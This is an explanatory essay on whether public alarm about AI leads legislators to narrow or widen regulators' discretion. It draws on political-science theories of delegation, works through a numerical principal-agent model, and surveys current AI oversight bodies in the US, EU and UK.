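# How public alarm about AI changes the discretion legislators give AI regulators

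## What regulatory discretion is and how it is measured

Regulatory discretion is the room a regulator has to choose policy. Legislators usually pass a safety law and leave an agency, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to apply it to particular firms and products. Some laws leave the agency almost nothing to decide, while others give it little more than a goal. The amount of discretion matters more when a technology frightens the public, because legislators then tend to pass new laws quickly. Some political scientists expect those laws to contain detailed rules that bind the regulator, while others expect them to grant broad power and hand the problem to the regulator. Legislation on artificial intelligence (AI) is now a test of both expectations.

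Legislators who want developers to test powerful AI models before release could write every detail into the statute. For example, any developer that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model would have to run a named test of whether the model helps people build biological weapons, the model would have to refuse 99 percent of the requests in that test, and the duty would start on January 1, 2028. The regulator would then have a score and a date to check. Legislators could instead direct an agency to require "appropriate" tests of models that pose serious risks. The agency would then decide which models count, which tests to run, what score is good enough and when the duty starts, and it could change all four decisions as the technology changes.

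No legislature has passed either text, but both resemble real laws. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) recounts that in the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the EPA to define "best". In 1973 Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent, which left the executive branch little to do but pay. Exact figures are much rarer in safety law. *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions* (2025), from the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes broad delegation, argues that Congress can write detailed laws and often has. But it concedes that Congress almost never sets a standard that needs technical fact-finding, such as a maximum concentration of lead in drinking water.

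### Powers less limits

Delegation is a legislature's grant of authority to an agency to make decisions or rules. Discretion is the authority the agency has left after the legislature's limits are taken into account. *The Constraining Power of the Purse* (Bolton and Thrower 2015) calls it "delegation net of constraints". In the paper's example, Congress can let the EPA set whatever limit it thinks acceptable for a chemical in waste water, or let it choose a limit between 100 and 500 parts per million. The EPA sets the limit in both cases, but it has much less discretion in the second.

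Legislators limit agencies' discretion because agencies can drift from what legislators intended. Once an agency has issued a rule, the House, the Senate and the president must agree on a new law to reverse it, so the rule survives if any one of them prefers it. A limit in the original statute is easier to enforce because a court can strike down a rule that breaches it.

Four instruments widen discretion:

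- Rulemaking power: the agency can write binding rules for a whole industry.
- Power over the law's scope: the agency can bring firms or products under the law, or let them out, without a new statute.
- Emergency orders: the agency can halt or restrict a product at once, without first making a general rule.
- Waivers: the agency can excuse a firm from a requirement.

Seven narrow it:

- Fixed thresholds: legislators write the number into the statute, and only they can change it.
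- Statutory deadlines: the agency must act by a date in the law.
- Hammers: a rule already in the statute takes effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline.
- Required procedures: the agency must hold hearings or consult other bodies before it acts.
- Reports to the legislature: the agency must account for its decisions at set intervals.
- Sunset dates: a power lapses unless legislators renew it.
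- Court review: a firm or citizen can ask a judge to overturn what the agency did.

A deadline alone controls when an agency decides but not what it decides, while a hammer replaces the agency's rule with the legislators' own.

AI laws differ most sharply in how much power they give regulators to decide which models and developers are covered. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of AI laws and proposals up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the European Union's AI Act with the state laws of California and New York. Under the EU act, the heaviest duties fall on models above 10^25 training operations, but the European AI Office can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. The two states cover only models above 10^26 operations from developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. California legislators considered but dropped a clause on smaller developers,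 which would only have had the attorney general report the danger to the legislature and wait for a further law.

### Counting provisions

The best-known numerical measure for comparing discretion across laws comes from Epstein and O'Halloran, who set out its formula in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999). They read summaries of 257 important US laws from 1947 to 1992 in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress and lists each law's major provisions. They counted a provision as delegating if it gave the executive branch significant room to make policy. The delegation ratio is the number of delegating provisions divided by the total number of provisions.

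Then they looked for fourteen types of constraint. Half the laws put a sunset on some power, 55 percent imposed reporting requirements, and 79 percent laid down how the agency must make its rules, while only 7 percent provided for an outside body to review the agency's work. The share of the fourteen types present in a law, multiplied by the delegation ratio, is the amount they subtract:

discretion = delegation ratio − (types of constraint present ÷ 14) × delegation ratio

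An invented AI law with ten provisions shows the coding at work.

| Provision | Delegates? | Type of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The law covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train | No | |
| 2. The agency may change that threshold by rule | Yes | |
| 3. Developers must publish a reasonable safety plan | No | |
| 4. The agency sets appropriate tests after a public hearing | Yes | Public hearing |
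| 5. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours | No | |
| 6. The agency may halt a release in an emergency, and the developer may appeal | Yes | Appeal |
| 7. Each violation costs $1 million | No | |
| 8. Developers may not punish whistleblowers | No | |
| 9. The agency reports to the legislature each year on its rules | No | Reporting |
| 10. The emergency power lapses after five years | No | Sunset |

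Three in ten of the invented law's provisions delegate authority, so its delegation ratio is 0.30. It contains four of the fourteen types of constraint, so the deduction is 4/14 × 0.30, or about 0.09, which leaves discretion of 0.21. The law would be fairly ordinary among the 257 real ones, which had an average delegation ratio of 0.28 and average discretion of 0.18. Only nine of the real laws scored above 0.5, and 25 scored zero, many of them on taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage.

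### What the ratio leaves out

The score gives every delegating provision the same weight. If legislators replaced the emergency power in the invented law with a power to set registration fees, and kept the appeal and the sunset, the score would stay at 0.21, although the regulator would have lost its only tool for stopping a dangerous release. Adding provisions that delegate no power also lowers the score. If legislators responded to an accident by adding ten more detailed duties for developers and left the agency's powers alone, the delegation ratio would fall from 0.30 to 0.15 and discretion from 0.21 to 0.11, yet the agency could still do everything it could do before. A drop in the ratio after public alarm may therefore mean only that the law got longer, not that legislators tightened control.

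The measure also misses discretion created by vague wording. Provision 3 counts as no delegation because it places a duty on developers, but whoever enforces it will have to decide what a "reasonable" plan is. The coding also records only whether a type of constraint appears, not how often. Bolton and Thrower point out that a law with a hundred time limits would therefore look less constrained than a law with one time limit and one reporting requirement. None of the fourteen types is a statutory deadline or a hammer as such, though one would expect legislators who distrust an agency and want quick action to use both.

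The summaries are also a weakness. Bolton and Thrower went back to two of the extreme cases. A 1968 tax and spending law scored zero for delegation, but Congress had capped the number of federal employees and given the budget director wide latitude to move vacant posts between agencies. A 1961 appropriation for Latin American development scored a perfect 1, although Congress had forbidden loans at excessive interest rates and a committee had demanded accounts twice a year in its report. Clouser McCann and Shipan (2022), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, found delegations in more than 99 percent of major laws from 1947 to 2016. Some of the gap between that figure and the 25 zero-delegation laws probably arises because Epstein and O'Halloran counted only grants of significant policy choice. Still, the interesting question is evidently how much a law delegates, not whether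 it does.

Counting provisions also leaves out money. An agency with wide powers and no staff has little real choice, and legislators set its budget long after they pass the law. Bolton and Thrower therefore built a measure from annual spending decisions, which they calculated for US agencies from 1980 to 2013. It divides the new money Congress gives an agency by the number of pages of instructions in the accompanying committee report. Unlike a count of provisions, it can show an agency losing discretion from one year to the next. They also found that agencies with more money get more instructions. On average, 1 percent more funding is associated with a report about 0.4 percent longer. Some scholars use the length of a statute to measure how tightly it binds an agency. This finding is a good reason to distrust that measure for laws that follow a disaster, because a long law may contain both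 more limits and more powers.

Newer methods use software to analyze the legal text itself instead of summaries. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (Vannoni, Ash and Morelli, 2020) parsed the sentences of US state statutes to find who may act, what they may do and how much detail legislators attached. State laws became more detailed after reforms that gave agencies more independence, as one would expect when legislators can no longer steer an agency directly. *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning* (Anastasopoulos and Bertelli, 2020) applied a learning algorithm to European Union law, but a trained researcher must first code examples for it. Bocconi University's *Machine learning helps us understand legislative texts* stresses this drawback, though Morelli, who co-wrote the rival parsing method, works there. *Identifying Delegation and Constraints in Legislative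 Texts* (Pagano, Franchino and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring discretion in the full sense, because its software looks for both grants of power and limits on it.

Researchers can also measure discretion by asking experts. *Where Is Presidential Power?* asked a panel of experts to compare policy areas in pairs and used their answers to estimate how much discretion US presidents have in each. Experts can take into account vague statutes, unspent money and the conduct of political appointees, which a count of provisions misses. But nobody can check their judgments against a text.

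### Whose attention counts

Salience is how much attention an issue gets. Public salience is attention from ordinary people. Politicians' attention shows up in hearings, bills and speeches, and the press's attention shows up in stories. All three often rise together after an accident, but a committee can spend a year on a subject that few voters have heard of. Hearings are especially hard to interpret. Epstein and O'Halloran used the number of hearings a committee holds as a measure of how technically complex its subjects are, so a burst of hearings on AI might mean that voters are worried, that legislators are worried, or that the subject is hard.

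The usual measure of the public's own attention is a question that the polling company Gallup has asked Americans for decades: what is the most important problem facing the country? Interviewers offer no list of answers, so an issue registers only if people bring it up themselves. The percentage who name an issue is its most-important-problem share. In a recession, fear of AI could grow while AI's share shrank, because more people would name jobs or prices. A low share is therefore weak evidence of calm, since a person can be badly frightened of AI and still name something else. A sudden jump is much better evidence of attention, and it amounts to public alarm when fear of harm comes with it.

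Press reports of alarm can't replace polls. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, mentions growing public anxiety about AI agents that escape their makers' control. The story shows what reporters were paying attention to, but polls are needed to show whether the public was too.

### Who oversees AI today

The US federal government has recently taken on a good deal of discretion over AI without any new statute, so counting statutory provisions would miss it. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to share powerful new models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,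 2026). By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and it was still unclear which models it covered.

The main oversight bodies, and what each could do in early December 2026:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It cannot block a release. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year and reported that it had no permanent leader and that its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House.
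- The US Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, can order civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect insecure systems, AI tools included. To private AI developers it mostly offers advice.
- The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can investigate and sue companies over "unfair or deceptive" practices. Congress wrote that phrase in 1938, so the commission has wide discretion over AI products without an AI law.
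- In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious AI incidents and the attorney general can seek fines. The state's law took effect in January 2026.
- In New York, an office of the Department of Financial Services registers large developers and will oversee their incident reports, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new team of state lawyers to enforce the law from January 1, 2027. Fines run to $1 million, and $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The office made its first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.
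- The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the group. Since August 2 it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) sets out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
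- Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent, on a budget about eight times CAISI's. Binding powers lie with older regulators in their own fields, such as Ofcom, which can fine online services under the Online Safety Act 2023.

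## The view that alarm makes legislators write tighter laws

Many political scientists expect public alarm to reduce regulators' discretion. *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (Lavertu 2013) describes "widespread agreement" that elected officials involve themselves more in an agency's decisions and give it less discretion when the public is paying attention. Few voters follow the rules for waste water, so a legislator gains little from learning the subject and can safely leave it to an agency. Once voters care, the legislator may win votes by spending time on the subject and may lose votes if the agency makes a bad decision.

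William Gormley, a political scientist, gave this idea its best-known form in 1986. He sorted regulatory issues by their salience and their technical complexity, and named a style of politics for each combination:

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Little public attention | Street-level politics | Board room politics |
| Much public attention | Hearing room politics | Operating room politics |

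For years, AI regulation looked like what Gormley calls board room politics, with specialists and companies settling obscure questions among themselves. An accident can quickly raise the salience of AI without making it less complex. AI would then move to the operating room, where politicians press for action on questions that mostly specialists can answer. His scheme therefore gives good reason to expect legislators to step in, but weaker reason to expect them to write the details. Ringquist, Worsham and Eisner (2003), in *Salience, complexity, and the legislative direction of regulatory bureaucracies*, found that salience and complexity both help predict when Congress legislates to direct an agency.

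Gormley also thought that the source of the pressure matters. In *Alternative Perspectives on Intergovernmental Relations*, a comment on telephone regulation, he argues that control by politicians and judges tends to be coercive and to deprive regulators of flexibility. Consumer advocates who appear at a regulator's hearings leave it free to take their good suggestions and ignore the rest. He had earlier found such advocates very active before the utility commissions of three-quarters of US states. People frightened by a new technology usually have no such hearing to attend, so they take their complaints to legislators, which on Gormley's account leaves regulators less discretion.

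### Why legislators don't wait and correct

Legislators who are paying attention could still give an agency broad power and step in if it goes wrong. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) explain in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* why that tends to fail. It is hard to get the House, the Senate and the president to agree on a reversal, and even when all three want to correct the agency, a new law usually won't restore the original bargain.

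McCubbins and colleagues show this with a legislature of three members. C, a one-person committee, is the only member who can propose bills, and members 1 and 2 can only vote. C proposes a bill that member 1 slightly prefers to the existing policy, and C and member 1 pass it. The agency then carries out a different policy, and everyone compares the next bill with the agency's policy. In the next session, C's best available partner is member 2, and those two pass a different bill. C and member 1 both end up worse off than under their original law, although nobody has changed their mind and everyone could see what the agency was doing. The result assumes that the game is played only once, and McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings complicate it.

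Legislators who understand this will want to bind the agency before it acts. McCubbins and colleagues say that if legislators can state their agreement as outcomes, the best solution is to write into the law precisely what the agency must achieve and how. If the right policy depends on specialist knowledge or changing facts, they can't do that, but they can still control the agency's procedure. For example, drug makers must prove that a drug is safe before they sell it, while under the chemicals law of the time the government had to prove that a chemical was dangerous. Neither rule determines what the agency decides about any product, but they favor different sides. Procedures that make an agency announce its plans early and answer objections also give the groups behind the original law time to complain to legislators before a new policy takes hold.

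AI fits the second case much better than the first, so this theory predicts that many of the limits in an AI law would be hearings, burdens of proof and duties to justify decisions, and fewer would be numerical.

The main evidence offered for this view is the history of US air pollution law. In 1970 Congress imposed few formal procedures on the new EPA. The EPA concluded that the law required uniform national standards for air quality, and that regions with cleaner air could let it get somewhat dirtier. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 1972 a federal court ruled that the EPA had to prevent that deterioration. The EPA then wrote rules that sorted regions into three classes and limited the extra pollution in each. After arguing about the rules for years, Congress enacted basically the same scheme in great detail in 1977. It also made the EPA keep a fuller written record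 and explain its rules more clearly.

McCubbins and colleagues conclude that Congress could not undo a judge's surprise ruling, so it protected itself against future surprises. This is good evidence that legislators tighten control after an unwelcome shock, but weaker evidence about the effect of public alarm, because the shock came from a court.

### Victories that may not last

Groups that want strict safety rules know that public alarm fades. Terry Moe, another political scientist, built a theory of agency design on this kind of worry in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), which Wikisum's notes on Moe, written by graduate students, quote at length. He argued that interest groups shape agencies more than politicians do. A group that has just won would ideally pick good professionals and give them reasonable freedom. But its opponents may win the next election and could use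 that freedom to gut the program. So the winners write detailed legislation that rigidly limits the agency's mandate and procedures, keep political appointees few, and let courts enforce the rules. In Moe's words, they choose designs they "would never favor on technical grounds alone".

The losers also influence the law, since the winners usually need some of their votes. They ask for hearings, appeals, cost assessments and chances to delay, because an agency slowed by procedure can do them less harm. Moe's example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US regulator of workplace safety. Labor unions that feared a hostile future government reduced the agency's discretion by adding awkward mechanisms to force it to act. Businesses, which wanted a weaker agency, reduced its discretion further by obtaining a fragmented structure in return for their agreement.

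*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* contrasts Moe's argument with the theory of agency drift. McCubbins and colleagues are mainly concerned with what an agency will do to the politicians who created it, while Moe is concerned with what later politicians will do to the agency. A safety group that fully trusts today's AI regulator could still demand a rigid law if it thinks voters will lose interest within two years but the companies' lobbyists won't. A group that expects to keep winning has little reason to restrict its own regulator. Moe's argument therefore predicts the tightest laws when alarm is intense and everyone expects it to be brief.

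### Taking the credit

Legislators also want voters to notice what they have done. Political scientists usually trace this point to David Mayhew's *The Electoral Connection*, which, in Epstein and O'Halloran's summary, describes members of Congress as seeking re-election by advertising, taking positions and claiming credit. A legislator who wrote a ban on releasing untested models has something better to quote in a speech than one who voted to let an agency consider appropriate tests.

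This is the weakest of the arguments. Epstein and O'Halloran describe an older theory, by Peter Aranson, Ernest Gellhorn and Glen Robinson, in which delegation passes both credit and blame to the agency. Legislators then write the law in detail only if delegating would give away more credit than blame. An accident increases both, and the rival view, that alarm leads legislators to hand over power, starts from the increase in blame. Legislators may also be able to earn the credit without writing a detailed law. Bull (2025), in *The Once and Future Legislature*, a Pacific Legal Foundation report, observes that members of Congress find it easier and safer to take credit for solving a problem without telling the agency how to solve it.

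In a model by the researchers Di Lonardo and Dragu, rising public attention to an issue pushes politicians toward symbolic and often excessive measures, and policy ends up further from what voters want, according to Bocconi University's *Fear of Losing Votes Pushes Democracy to Losing Itself*. The leading case is terrorism, where voters judge governments on perceived results rather than the details of policy. A symbolic measure against AI companies, such as a huge fine, can be very hard on the industry without limiting the regulator's discretion.

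### A model of the choice

A small model can show exactly when alarm should lead to tighter control. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, surveys such models. They generally assume that an agency's goals differ from the legislators', that the agency knows more than they do, and that nobody controls outcomes completely. The outcome is therefore the policy plus some random variable. In Gersen's example, the number of lives saved by a rule requiring automatic restraints in cars depends partly on whether drivers respond by driving more aggressively.

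Suppose a legislature is deciding how much room to give an AI regulator. All the numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates.

1. The outcome is the amount of risk that remains, measured from the level the legislators would accept. They want 0. Above 0 there is too much risk, and below 0 the rules cost more than the extra safety is worth.
2. The outcome equals the policy plus a shock. A policy of 0 is the legislators' best guess at the right rules, negative numbers are stricter rules, and positive numbers are looser ones.
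3. The shock is how much more dangerous AI turns out to be than the legislators expected. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between −R and R.
4. Only the agency sees the shock, and it sees it before it sets the policy.
5. The agency wants an outcome of *a*, which lies between 0 and R. It is a little too friendly to industry.
6. The law lets the agency move the policy by at most *d* in either direction. This number is the agency's discretion.
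7. The legislators' loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 0, so one large miss hurts them more than several small ones.

Suppose R is 10 and *a* is 3. If the legislators allow no discretion, the outcome equals the shock, and the average loss is R²/3, or 33.3. If they set no limit, the agency offsets every shock and the outcome is always 3, for a loss of 9. The legislators therefore do far better giving a somewhat biased expert agency full discretion than giving it none.

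The best limit lies between those extremes. Changing the limit matters only when it constrains the agency. Under a fairly generous limit, this happens only when AI proves much safer than expected and the agency wants to loosen the rules a lot. If the shock is −8, for example, the agency would like to loosen by 11 to reach its target of 3. A limit of 7 lets it loosen by only 7, so the outcome is −1.

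In general, the agency hits the limit whenever the shock is below *a* − *d*. The outcome is then the shock plus *d*, so it can fall anywhere from −(R − *d*) up to *a*. Raising the limit slightly would raise all these outcomes by the same amount. The legislators would gain where the outcome is below 0 and lose where it is above 0. Gains and losses balance when the range is centered on 0, which means that R − *d* equals *a*:

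best limit: d = R − a

If the limit were tighter than this, the agency would sometimes also be unable to make the rules strict enough, and the legislators would gain in both respects by loosening it.

The expected loss follows from the same picture. At the best limit the agency runs into it with probability *a*/R, and the outcome is then equally likely to be anywhere between −*a* and *a*, for an average loss of *a*²/3. The rest of the time the agency gets exactly what it wants and the loss is *a*². Together:

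expected loss = (1 − a/R) × a² + (a/R) × a²/3 = a² − 2a³/(3R)

With R at 10 and *a* at 3, the best limit is 7 and the expected loss is 7.2. The legislators do only slightly better than with no limit.

### Caring more is not enough

Now suppose that voters become alarmed and punish every bad outcome three times as hard. The losses from limits of 6, 7 and 8 all triple, so 7 remains the best choice. The same is true of any other multiple. In this model, intense fear of AI therefore gives legislators no reason to change the regulator's discretion. If alarm does lead to tighter laws, it must change something besides the overall size of the losses.

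One possibility is that alarm makes legislators more willing to do the work of drafting. They could study the subject, hold hearings and write a detailed statute that leaves the agency nothing to decide. Epstein and O'Halloran note that even giving an agency clearer goals and guidelines takes significant time and expertise. Suppose the work is a burden of 5 to the legislators, in the same units as their losses, and the finished statute still misses the right outcome by an amount equally likely to fall anywhere between −4 and 4. The average loss from those misses is 4²/3, or 5.3, compared with 7.2 from delegating. At normal levels of attention, the detailed statute isn't worth the work, because it reduces the average loss by only 1.9. Alarm multiplies that reduction but doesn't change the burden of drafting, so legislators should write the details themselves once the weight on each loss exceeds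 about 2.7.

The other possible explanation is that legislators become more suspicious of the regulator. After an accident, the press and opposition politicians ask why the regulator allowed it, and legislators may decide that the regulator is closer to the industry than they had thought. If they now believe that *a* is 6, the best limit falls from 7 to 4, even if they care no more about AI than before. The expected loss from delegating rises to 21.6, so detailed drafting is worthwhile at any weight above about 0.3, including the normal weight of 1.

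| Weight on losses | Agency's target, a | Cost of delegating with the best limit | Cost of a detailed statute, drafting included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calm) | 3 | 7.2 | 10.3 |
| 3 (alarm) | 3 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| 1 (calm) | 6 | 21.6 | 10.3 |
| 3 (alarm) | 6 | 64.8 | 21.0 |

In these figures, suspicion affects the choice much more than alarm does. Tripling the weight only just favors a detailed statute, while doubling the agency's distance from the legislators clearly favors one. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but a scandal about a regulator's closeness to industry is probably a better sign that a tight law is coming than a poll showing that people are worried.

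The result also depends heavily on how accurate the legislators' own rules would be. If their statute could miss by up to 5 in either direction, its average loss would be 8.3, which is worse than the 7.2 from delegating to the mildly biased agency. No amount of alarm would then justify writing the statute, even if drafting took no effort. The break-even point is a maximum miss of about 4.6. Against the agency with a target of 6, legislators could miss by up to 8 and still do better than by delegating, before counting the effort of drafting. Legislators who know little should therefore write detailed rules only when they deeply distrust the regulator. Alarm also makes legislators hurry, which will probably make their statute miss by more.

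Legislators might also be wrong to suspect the agency. With *a* at 3 and a limit of 7, the outcome should never be worse than 3. If an accident reveals an outcome of 6, the legislators were wrong about something, but they can't tell from the accident what it was. The agency may have been more lenient than they believed. Or it may have tightened the rules as far as the limit allowed against a shock of 13, which is outside the range they thought possible. In the second case, R is larger than they supposed and the best limit is higher, which is one of the arguments for the opposite view.

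### Can legislators write the details?

Skeptics of detailed lawmaking object that legislators don't know enough to write technical rules. They note, as Bull reports, that Congress employs at most a few thousand staff, while federal agencies employ more than two million. McCubbins and colleagues accept much of this objection, since they recommend precise laws only where the coalition can say what outcome it wants.

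Bull tested the objection by reading the statutes behind major federal regulations issued in 2014 and 2018. Congress had given at least reasonably detailed instructions about half the time. Where it gave little guidance on substance, it often told the agency how to reach a decision, for example by consulting a committee of experts. Bull wants Congress to delegate less and coded the statutes himself, so that share is best treated as a rough estimate. His sample also mixes ordinary statutes with disaster laws, so it provides evidence of what Congress can do but little evidence of what it does under pressure.

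A better reply is that legislators can usually borrow the details instead of inventing them. In the 1977 air pollution law, Congress borrowed from the EPA, which had already written and defended a working scheme of regional classes and limits. In 2008, Congress borrowed from a standards body when it made an industry-wide toy safety standard mandatory. Legislators can also borrow from other legislatures. New York's AI law came after California's and has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

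If borrowing a ready-made text cut the model's drafting cost from 5 to 1, the detailed statute would cost 6.3 in total, less than delegation to the mildly biased agency even with no alarm. So the supply of usable text may matter as much as public opinion. Legislators who act after an AI accident will find much more to copy than those who wrote the first bills, which makes a detailed law more likely than it was in 2023.

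But the companies being regulated may supply the details of a tighter law. Epstein and O'Halloran quote an account of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 in which Congress largely left it to the industries themselves to produce the law's many exact figures. AI companies know more than anyone about how to test their models, and they would willingly help draft the law. Legislators who distrust a regulator for being too close to those companies could end up writing the companies' preferences into the statute itself, where only another statute can remove them.

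## The view that alarm makes legislators hand regulators more power

Some political scientists think frightened voters lead legislators to give regulators more power, the opposite of the effect Gormley and Moe describe. A legislator who writes the details of a safety law has to answer for them if they fail, and they think voting on specifics becomes dangerous when many people are watching. In what they call blame avoidance, legislators instead give an agency broad powers to deal with the problem, so that the agency takes the blame if a decision goes wrong.

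Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, asked why Congress sets up agencies when it could write a rule and let the courts enforce it. He collected explanations from earlier work. Legislators may believe that agencies are better at regulating, hold an ideology that favors administrators, be unsure how the regulation will work out, or want to escape the costs of regulating directly, including political costs. Most of these explanations are compatible, and Fiorina declined to choose among them.

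*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver 1986) explains why the political costs might matter most. Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. Weaver expects them to keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the buck and jump on bandwagons. After a major accident, legislators can't keep the subject off the agenda, but they can jump on the bandwagon by voting for a popular law and pass the buck by leaving every hard decision in it to an agency.

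Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detailed AI law has a 70 percent chance of succeeding. If success wins the legislator who wrote it 10 points of support and failure loses 10, the legislator can expect to gain 4 points. If failure loses 30 instead, the legislator can expect to lose 2. If leaving the details to an agency halves both the credit and the blame, the expected loss falls to 1. In a calm year, the legislator could avoid even that loss by doing nothing, but after an accident, doing nothing is probably the worst choice. The argument holds only if voters punish failure more than they reward success and the agency absorbs some of the blame.

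### Wording that both sides can vote for

Alarm also gives legislators less time to settle their disagreements. *Legislating for Litigation*, a study of how Congress divides work between agencies and courts, gives the usual explanation for vague statutes. Legislators want credit for a law with an impressive title without defending divisive specifics, and a vague law can pass where a specific one would lack the votes. For example, members can agree to ban sex discrimination at work but disagree about whether the ban covers independent contractors, exempts religious employers or reaches unintentional discrimination, which leaves an agency or a court to decide.

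Disagreement alone doesn't explain vagueness, though. Suppose the House wants tests for AI models above 10^25 training operations, the Senate wants them only above 10^27, and both would rather have a law than nothing. They could agree on 10^26. Vague wording becomes attractive if their supporters would see 10^26 as giving in, or if each chamber expects the agency to take its side. A duty to test "advanced models, as the agency defines them" lets both chambers claim a win. Compromise may also be harder than in this example. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue in *Fear of Democracy* that rules about risk also endorse one contested cultural vision over another, and people are less willing to compromise on those visions.

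McCubbins and Page (1983), in *A Theory of the Choice of Regulatory Form*, model legislators, officials and interest groups under both conflict and uncertainty. In their model, legislators who are less sure what a regulation will do give the agency more say over its content but also impose more procedures on the agency. Conflict between interest groups strengthens both tendencies. A divided legislature might therefore respond to an AI accident with a law that gives the regulator broader powers and requires more hearings. Epstein and O'Halloran's score could change little in that case, because it would subtract the added procedures from the added powers.

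The evidence that conflict makes laws vague is mixed. *Legislating for Litigation* examined significant US regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008 and found that Congress wrote policy in about twice as much detail where it relied heavily on lawsuits for enforcement. The difference was especially large on controversial subjects. Its explanation is that legislators find judges harder to supervise than agencies, so they have more reason to be specific when judges will interpret the law. Members who disagree can evidently write detailed laws when they think vagueness is too risky. So after an AI accident, legislators are more likely to write a vague law if an agency will enforce it than if private lawsuits will.

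### Acting within hours

In some emergencies, legislators have no time to write policy. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule compare the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 with the financial crisis of 2008 and argue that public demands for swift action, massive uncertainty and legislators' awareness of their own ignorance force Congress to "hand the reins to the executive and hope for the best". They call this the Schmittian view, after the German jurist Carl Schmitt. The older Madisonian view, after James Madison, is that the executive should wait for public debate and authorization from Congress, or at most take temporary measures until Congress meets.

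Both crises fit their account fairly well. A week after the 2001 attacks, Congress authorized the president to use "necessary and appropriate force" against al Qaeda and related groups. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for about $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with almost no limits on how it chose them. The House voted the plan down, and the stock market fell even more sharply than it had at the start of the crisis. Congress then approved the core of the request, added further powers, and set up oversight whose strength was uncertain.

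Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, found that governments got less than they wanted from the US counterterrorism laws of 2001 and Britain's Terrorism Act of 2006. The American laws gave the president less than he proposed, but they added large new powers to the earlier law. The earlier law is the better baseline here, because an agency can't lose a power it only asked for. Posner and Vermeule also found that the Bush administration asserted its authority less aggressively in 2008 than in 2001, which they attribute partly to its loss of popularity and credibility. Trust in the people who will use the power therefore seems to matter even in an emergency.

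Congress can also grant emergency powers in advance. Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, points out that financial regulators often have only hours to prevent a collapse. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances", which its statute doesn't define. Congress granted this power in 1932, during the Great Depression, and the Fed used it in 2008 for an $85 billion rescue of the insurance company AIG, so an agency may still be using discretion from one crisis decades later. Limits written during a crisis may not last as long. The Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law of October 2001, had a sunset clause, but Menon notes that Congress later made most of the affected provisions permanent.

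Menon wants Congress to define the triggers, tools and duration of emergency powers before a crisis. That is probably easier for banks than for AI, because legislators have seen many bank runs and know roughly what one looks like.

### When nobody understands the hazard

An accident may show legislators how little they know, which is a better argument for lasting discretion than the need for speed. If speed were the only problem, they could give the agency broad power temporarily and write the details after the panic. In the model of an AI regulator, R is how far the danger could differ from what legislators expect, and *a* is how far the agency's aims are from theirs. With R at 10 and *a* at 3, the best limit on the agency was 7, and the legislators' loss from delegating was 7.2.

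Suppose an accident shows that nobody understands the technology, and R doubles to 20. The best limit rises to 20 − 3, or 17. The expected cost of delegating becomes:

3² − (2 × 3³) ÷ (3 × 20) = 9 − 0.9 = 8.1

The loss from delegating rises only slightly because the agency sees the shock and can offset nearly all of it. Legislators do much worse by writing the statute themselves. If the largest amount by which their statute could miss also doubles, from 4 to 8, its average loss is 8²/3, or 21.3, before counting the effort of drafting. Delegation is therefore better for them however much they care. It would be better even with a smaller increase, once the largest possible miss passes about 4.9.

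| What the accident reveals | R | a | Best limit | Cost of delegating | Cost of a detailed statute, drafting included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 | 3 | 7 | 7.2 | 10.3 |
| The regulator is too close to industry | 10 | 6 | 4 | 21.6 | 10.3 |
| Nobody understands the hazard | 20 | 3 | 17 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| Both | 20 | 6 | 14 | 28.8 | 26.3 |

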